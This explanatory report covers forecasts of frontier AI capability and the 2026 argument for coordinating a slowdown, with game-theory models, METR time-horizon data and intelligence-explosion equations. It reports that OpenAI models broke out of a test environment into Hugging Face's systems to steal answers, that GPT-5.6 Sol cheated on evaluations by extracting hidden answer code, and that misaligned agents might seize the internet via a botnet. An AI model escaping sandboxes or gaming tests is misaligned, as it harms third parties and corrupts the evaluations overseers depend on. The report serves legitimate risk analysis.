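# Forecasting the stakes of future frontier AI, and whether they justify coordinating now

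## The argument and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the summer of 2026, many people inside those companies began to argue publicly that developers and governments should prepare to limit how fast the systems improve. They expect that later systems could do far more harm than present ones, and they draw on game theory to argue that competitors may all go fast even when they would all gain from going slower. The best-known short version of the argument is Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement that company employees published in July.

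In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and he called this process an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now covers any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In the 2010s researchers wrote formal models of developers who skimp on safety to win a race. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked in a 2023 open letter for a pause on training the largest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, but that slowing down makes sense now.

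### The premises

Here, "capability" means what a system can do when it tries, whatever its aims. The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Capability will keep growing, perhaps abruptly. Forecasters test the steady part by extrapolating measured trends. They test the abrupt part by estimating the chance that AI systems sharply accelerate AI research itself.
2. The severity of a failure grows with capability. A failure is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, through misuse, accident or misalignment (the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend), and severity is how much harm it does. The test is to estimate the harm that more capable systems could do.
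3. The probability of failure will not fall fast enough to offset this. To check it, one has to combine the estimates of probability and harm.
4. No party will slow down alone. Models of how developers respond to rising stakes bear on this, and so do models of bargaining between states.
5. Coordination takes time to build. Coordination means that developers or states limit their own conduct on the understanding that others do the same. How much the lead time matters comes out when one compares acting now with waiting.
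6. So coordination should begin now. This needs the same comparison, and then a check of whether an actual proposal would deliver what the argument promises.

According to the first three premises, expected harm will rise. The fourth is the reason the problem will not correct itself, since a company that saw the harm coming might otherwise just slow down. The fifth is the reason to coordinate now rather than at some later point.

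The conclusion still does not strictly follow without the assumption that coordination would prevent more harm than it causes, and several people who signed the July statement are unsure of that. "Begin" is also ambiguous, since it could mean starting to build the means of slowing down or starting to slow down. Amodei asks for an actual slowdown, in a three-step plan, whereas the July statement asks only for the means.

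### Expected value

The expected value of a gamble is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up over all outcomes. The expected stakes of AI failures are the same sum, with severity as the value. The following example uses invented figures for one year's use of a present system and of its more capable successor.

| | Present system | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor breach | 10% × $10 million = $1 million | 5% × $1 billion = $50 million |
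| Major outage | 1% × $1 billion = $10 million | 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million |
| Expected stakes | $11 million | $550 million |

The successor's developers have halved the chance of each failure, but each failure would do a hundred times the harm, so the expected stakes are fifty times higher. To keep the expected stakes at $11 million, the developers would have had to cut both probabilities a hundredfold. Stated exactly, premise 3 is that expected stakes rise whenever severity grows by a larger factor than probability falls. About nine tenths of each total comes from the major outage, which is the rarer event, and forecasters have the least data on rare events.

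Amodei's own argument takes this form. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is just as misaligned but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

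The reasoning assumes that misalignment stays fixed while capability rises. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) gives a reason to question this. He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices that developers and societies make, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He can hold both views, since slowing down is meant to leave time for work that lowers the probability. But then premise 3 is partly a forecast of how hard companies will work on safety, and nobody can infer that from a capability trend.

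### Three meanings of "stakes"

When people say that the stakes are rising, they may have any of three quantities in mind.

The prize is what a company or state gains by being first to a more capable system, and a bigger prize is a reason to go faster. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a sense of the money involved, reporting that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

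Another is the loss a racer would itself suffer if its system failed. It might lose customers, its licence to operate or, in the worst scenarios, everything. The bigger this potential loss, the more reason the racer has to be careful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face breach the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and, according to Axios, said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

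Losses can also fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which did not build the models that broke into it. Economists call such a loss an externality, and a purely self-interested company ignores it unless something makes the company pay for it, as legal liability can. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to stay liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even where they have complied with AI regulation.

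In premises 2 and 3, "expected stakes" means expected harm to anyone, which includes the racer's own loss and the loss to others but not the prize. Claims that rising stakes will make rivals cooperate usually rely on the racers' own losses, while claims that rising stakes will make them race harder rely on the prize, and those losses and the prize can grow at the same time.

### The prisoner's dilemma

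The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model for premise 4. Suppose that companies A and B each choose whether to race or to pace, where pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capability grows without halting it. The prize is worth 10. If both companies make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected value of 5. If only one races, it wins the prize. Each company that races also adds an expected loss of 2 to both companies, because a bad failure by one would hurt the other too. Each cell lists A's result first.

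| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| A races | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by pacing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A by 3 in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by pacing. Both racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Both pacing is not an equilibrium, because either company could go from 5 to 8 by racing, which also makes a bare promise to pace unreliable. A penalty for racing larger than 3 would make pacing the better choice, provided that someone could verify who was racing. This fits what experts told Nolan, that no single company can credibly slow down by itself and that the companies want neutral, government-backed checks on whether a slowdown is happening.

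The advantage of 3 is the extra share of the prize that racing brings (5) minus the loss that a racer brings on itself (2). A bigger prize would increase this advantage. If the self-inflicted loss rose above 5, the dilemma would go away, because each company would rather pace whatever the other did. The table doesn't include the loss to everyone else, so the size of that loss doesn't affect either company's choice.

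Axios calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, but Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, seems to disagree. He writes that coordination becomes possible once people in the various companies, and in China and the United States, see that the others want to slow down too. In the table above that knowledge would change nothing, because A does better by racing whatever B does. It would help if each company preferred pacing together to racing alone. Both pacing would then be an equilibrium, as both racing is, and the companies would lack only confidence in each other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Which game the companies are in depends on the sizes of the prize and of the racers' own losses.

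Taken literally, premise 4 is also too strong. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed a training run. According to Mynavi News, the company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and better protect the model's parameters. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

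Premise 4 can also be challenged at the level of countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. A slower leader gives its followers less to copy, so the article concludes that the United States could probably slow down without China's agreement and keep a lead. But this estimate covers only one pair of countries, and doesn't apply to a single American company with American rivals. A more defensible version of premise 4, which is compatible with a six-week delay, is that no company will slow down alone by as much, or for as long, as the danger would warrant.

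### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July statement makes one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance ..." for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

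*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) of the list as it stood on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, with a few from smaller companies. The number later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the later list adds Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. So the list is good evidence that many senior people take the argument seriously, but poor evidence of what the average employee thinks. *Employees at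 the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, while Meta declined to comment.

That headline overstates the text. The statement does not propose a pause or call for any company to slow down now. Business Standard notes that it also does not specify what the mechanisms would look like. It sets no threshold at which pacing would start and gives no probability or estimate of harm.

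Set beside the premises, the statement covers some well and others barely:

- Premise 1 is there in its abrupt form. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody can predict how much that would speed things up.
- Premise 2 is missing. Nothing in the text connects more capability to worse failures.
- Premise 3 is there in part. Capability may outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and society may need time for security and oversight. Whether the probability of failure would otherwise stay high is left to the reader.
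- Premise 4 is explicit, for companies and for countries.
- Premise 5 is half there. The tools do not exist yet, but the text gives no idea of how long they would take to build.
- The conclusion appears in its weaker form, as a request for tools.

Thezvi regards the omissions as good drafting. The organisers separated preparation from action and did not spell out the worst dangers, so people who disagree about action and about those dangers can still sign.

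The signatories' comments, which akrolsmir also copied, supply the missing parts of the argument. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, gives premise 2, writing that new models every couple of weeks will significantly increase the consequences of misuse and misalignment. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, gives the rest of premise 5, arguing that nobody can safely invent a pacing mechanism during a crisis, so people must research and test it beforehand. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly compares politics to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

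The comments also show that the signatories did not have to agree on whether a slowdown is needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" if humanity is to survive, and his colleague David Clyde fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down in case it becomes dangerous. Song thinks the world may never need that option.

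They differ over whether pacing would help. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Sutskever warns in a comment on the statement's site that a bad implementation could make things worse. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, objects that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems, where outsiders could not examine it. These doubts all concern the assumption that the numbered argument leaves out, that coordination does more good than harm.

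They also disagree about who should act. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government intervenes. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are too serious for voluntary commitments and wants binding regulation now. On China, Dylan Moore of OpenAI does not want the United States to slow down while its competitors advance, whereas Michael Thiessen of Google writes that China has shown that it wants to work together on safety and that Americans should accept. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thinks that American companies could coordinate fairly easily among themselves, and that an arms race between the two countries is a much larger danger.

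## Extrapolating capability from measured trends

Premise 1 in its steady form is a claim about a trend, so people can check it much as economists check a growth forecast. The forecaster picks a measure of capability, decides how far back the data should go, collects the measure's value for past models by release date, and fits a line. Then they extend the line and state how wrong it could be.

### How METR builds a time horizon

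The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, based on over a hundred software tasks.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% version. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. The full set ran from one second to 16 hours of human work. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the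 human time. One can write the curve in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, which is a 50% success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes, but the model would complete roughly one in five tasks that take a person 48 hours. So a model with a five-hour 50% horizon can't reliably do five hours of work, though it may complete some much longer tasks.

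The 50% horizon has grown enormously in a few years. Most of these figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

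### How the window changes the forecast

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. METR's own fits, which use many more models, show the same acceleration. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and thought the trend might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Many people now use a round figure of four months, including Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

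If the doubling time is d, a horizon of H grows to H × 2^(T/d) after time T. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours today. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 hours | 24 months |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 14 months |
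| 89 days | 275 hours | 10 months |

The choice of window alone changes the one-year forecast fivefold, and would change the two-year forecast more than 25-fold. Forecasts of dates vary less, because the slowest trend's doubling time is about 2.4 times the fastest's, so it takes about 2.4 times as long to reach any milestone. This matters for planning, because deciding when a safeguard must be ready requires a date.

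A trend fitted to a long window draws on more models but averages over periods when companies built them quite differently, while a short window fits current methods better but rests on only a handful of models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* accepts that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Spending on it could rise very quickly while it was a small part of companies' computing budgets, but not once it is a large part. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the fastest trend for many years, but it is less helpful for forecasting the next twelve months.

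The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, those bounds would grow to about 42 and 528 hours in a year. Uncertainty about the present level, which a forecast omits if it gives only the doubling time, can therefore matter more than uncertainty about the trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who distrusts one set of tasks can use a measure that combines many. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assigns each model a capability number and each benchmark (a standard test) a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that together best reproduce the known scores. Forecasters can then compare models that never took the same test. If model A took only an easy test, model C only a hard one, and model B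 both, B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which helps place A and C on the same scale.

This lets Epoch replace tests that have become too easy without starting the series again. But an index point, unlike an hour of work, has no natural meaning, so the useful figures are growth rates compared with other growth rates. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth about 17% faster, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

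At Anthropic the change looks much larger. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) relays these figures, which depend partly on which models are counted. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos, with growth at the old rate on either side. He thinks this reading is untenable once the unreleased models are included. The distinction matters a great deal for a forecast because a one-off step raises next year's level by a fixed amount, while a faster rate raises it more every year. Outsiders normally can't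 see the unreleased models, so most public forecasts start from data several months behind the frontier.

### When the measurements stop working

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

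Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR also has far fewer long tasks than short ones, and has often guessed, rather than measured, how long people would need for them. A confidence interval that widens from one model to the next, especially at its upper end, is a warning sign of this problem. In January, METR had already said that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

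Cheating makes a model's horizon even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The fitted horizon is higher if evaluators count such runs as successes than if they count them as failures, and METR found that this choice made a large difference. METR also thinks that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two honest evaluators could get different horizons for the same model.

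METR has responded by changing what it measures. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and rating a set of conceptual arguments. The newest results, from 20 November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, so the slowdown that some forecasters expected in 2026 has not clearly arrived.

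### From benchmarks to real work

Even if the measurements were perfect, they would still cover a special sort of work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists how the original tasks differ from ordinary jobs, and METR had itself admitted most of these differences. A computer can score all the tasks, none involves other agents, and few punish mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource sparingly. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

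His objection about METR's testers affects the level of the horizon more than the trend. If the testers took twice as long as a typical professional, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task. The point about realism is harder to answer, because companies can train models directly on work that a computer can check, and models could improve faster at that work than at other work.

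Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources is about 20 times as long as on METR's set. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon a half or a third as long as METR's. By these estimates, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's set would have a horizon of about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 hours on ordinary company tasks.

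METR's November update found the same weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

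Some of the best data on actual use comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

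Fitting METR's curve to these numbers, with each group of tasks placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is very rough, with two points for each curve, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. But it suggests that models in real use have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

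In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI does in practice, and that the gap is growing. He compares OpenAI's growth with the forecasts at the 80% success rate, where progress was slowest. Redwood Research thinks the gap on company tasks is a factor of two or three and isn't growing quickly. Naam's case looks strong on the question of when AI can replace workers, because employers need reliability. It is weaker on the risk of harm, since an attacker who can try many times may need only one success and can often tell at once whether an attack worked.

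### Forecasts by judgement

Some forecasters survey people instead of extending a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, publishes a combined forecast. People can allow for things that a trend line omits, such as a shortage of chips, a new law, or a suspicion that the benchmarks are misleading. But nobody can fully see how they reached their numbers, and their answers depend on how the question defines its terms. One long-running Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI requires, among other things, that a single system can play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A forecast date for that can't be compared directly with a date for a one-month time horizon.

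The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines the two methods by building explicit models whose results its members then adjust by judgement. It used to base its forecasts of an "automated coder" mainly on METR's horizons. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

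By August the group had doubts about the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that they didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling should come faster than the last, which can move the forecast date by years. The group therefore added two forecasts, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method estimates how fast the gain over normal speed doubles. If engineers work at 1.5 times their normal speed, that gain is 0.5.

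On 10 November the group shortened its timelines much further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

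Several of their methods are simple trend fits, and the dates differ:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste, the skill of picking and designing good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that employees themselves report gives mid-2028. The group notes that employees may exaggerate.
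- The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's November estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, gives a median of February 2027. When the group also requires the runs to match a lower estimate for May, the date moves later again.

These pieces of evidence are not independent. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the update, and it covers only one company. The authors also wrote quickly and warn that the modelling may contain mistakes, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people are treating a possibility as the default. On either view, the chance is too large for a planner to ignore.

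### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra's forecast is a good one to check because she gave numbers and explained them. In January 2026 the leading horizon was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to a median of 24 in case growth had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out and was measured at 12 hours. Growth from that level would reach about 32 hours by December at the old seven-month doubling time, and about 68 at a four-month doubling time. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But if the true horizon was near the bottom of METR's interval, the seven-month trend would reach only about 14 hours by December, so the evidence was not yet conclusive.

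Other forecasts also underestimated progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Redwood Research had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be about 4 times as long as METR's, not 20 times as long. The AI Futures Project now infers a speed-up in AI progress for November that its August model had given a less than 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

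These cases don't prove that forecasters are always too cautious, since people who have just been surprised are more likely to write about it. *AI 2027* has a mixed record. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later, but Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

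## Estimating the chance of a sudden acceleration

A trend line can't predict a capability jump, which is a gain much larger or faster than the recent trend implies. A jump can happen in two ways. A steadily improving model may become good enough to do a particular task, so its success rate on it leaps even though the underlying progress hasn't sped up. Or progress itself may speed up, as many researchers expect if AI systems take over AI research.

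### When smooth progress looks sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step the completion rate is 12%, at 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. The per-step success rate has risen by only about a quarter, but a test of the whole task would show the model going from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

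Researchers have argued about how many jumps are of this sort. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well. They called these abilities "emergent", meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until it reached about 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they gave models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump became a smooth curve.

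Later work supports a position in between. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality and then improved, even under scoring that gives partial credit. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training small models directly on a task makes the jump appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have the ability.

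The "mirage" result is only partly reassuring to someone forecasting harm. A hack that fails partway often does little damage, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure danger. But a forecaster who tracks the success rate on single steps can sometimes see a jump in the all-or-nothing score coming, and that jump doesn't require any change in the single-step trend.

### How AI research could feed on itself

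The most commonly proposed cause of a real change in the rate of progress is a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful recent account of it. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI.

The loop starts when AI systems take over research tasks from people, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. This workforce finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using existing chips. An AI company uses these improvements to build a system that is more capable or cheaper to run, and puts it to work on research almost immediately. This enlarges the workforce again, so the next improvements can come sooner.

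Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use a better algorithm without first building a factory, whereas better chips take years to reach data centres. Older technologies have had feedback loops too. Better chips help engineers design better chips, for instance, but people still do much of the work, and faster computers don't increase the number of engineers. If AI did all the research, every improvement in AI would speed up the whole process.

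The AI workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies currently employ. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, a day's tokens would amount to about 20 million researcher-days of work, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction.

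This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than present systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. The 20 million AI researchers would also have to share one company's chips for their experiments, so each could run far fewer experiments and would be much less productive than a human researcher is now.

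### Why an r of 1 is the dividing line

A bigger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect wins. Let R be cumulative research effort and A the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets from the same chips. Then r is the number of times A doubles when R doubles:

A = R^r

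After full automation, AI systems supply all the research effort, so R grows at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce supplying that effort is twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| r | Effort needed, compared with the last doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
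|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 14.3 months | 17.0 months |
| 1.0 | 2.00 times | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 9.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 8.6 months | 6.2 months |

When r is exactly 1, the extra difficulty and the extra workers cancel out, and progress continues at a steady rate. When r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last unless the company adds more chips or people. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

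Taken literally, an r of 1.5 implies infinitely many doublings in less than five years. This is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before then. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before that happens.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared historical progress in three subfields of AI research with the growth of research labour, which they measured by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% credible intervals, the ranges that they think have a 90% chance of containing the true value, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of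 the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

A count of authors is a rough measure of research effort. If useful ideas came from neighbouring subfields growing at a different rate, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

Computing power is a more serious problem, because it grew very quickly during the period the data cover. Some algorithms, such as the transformer behind modern language models, give large gains only when a company trains with a lot of computing power. An estimate that attributes the whole gain to researchers therefore overstates what they could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, which is what the toy model assumes.

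Existing estimates also use training efficiency, which is how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given quality. The theory needs the efficiency of running a trained model, because the size of an automated workforce depends on it. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research effort has similar returns for both kinds of efficiency.

Some errors would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, including better ways of letting models use tools. Counting AI researchers also misses gains in their quality, which matter because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one.

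Finally, economists have checked these equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold at the rates an intelligence explosion would involve. The data give some reason to think that r is above 1, but they are a weak basis for a precise forecast.

### The tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation is in their supplementary material, and uses this equation for the rate at which software quality A grows:

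dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

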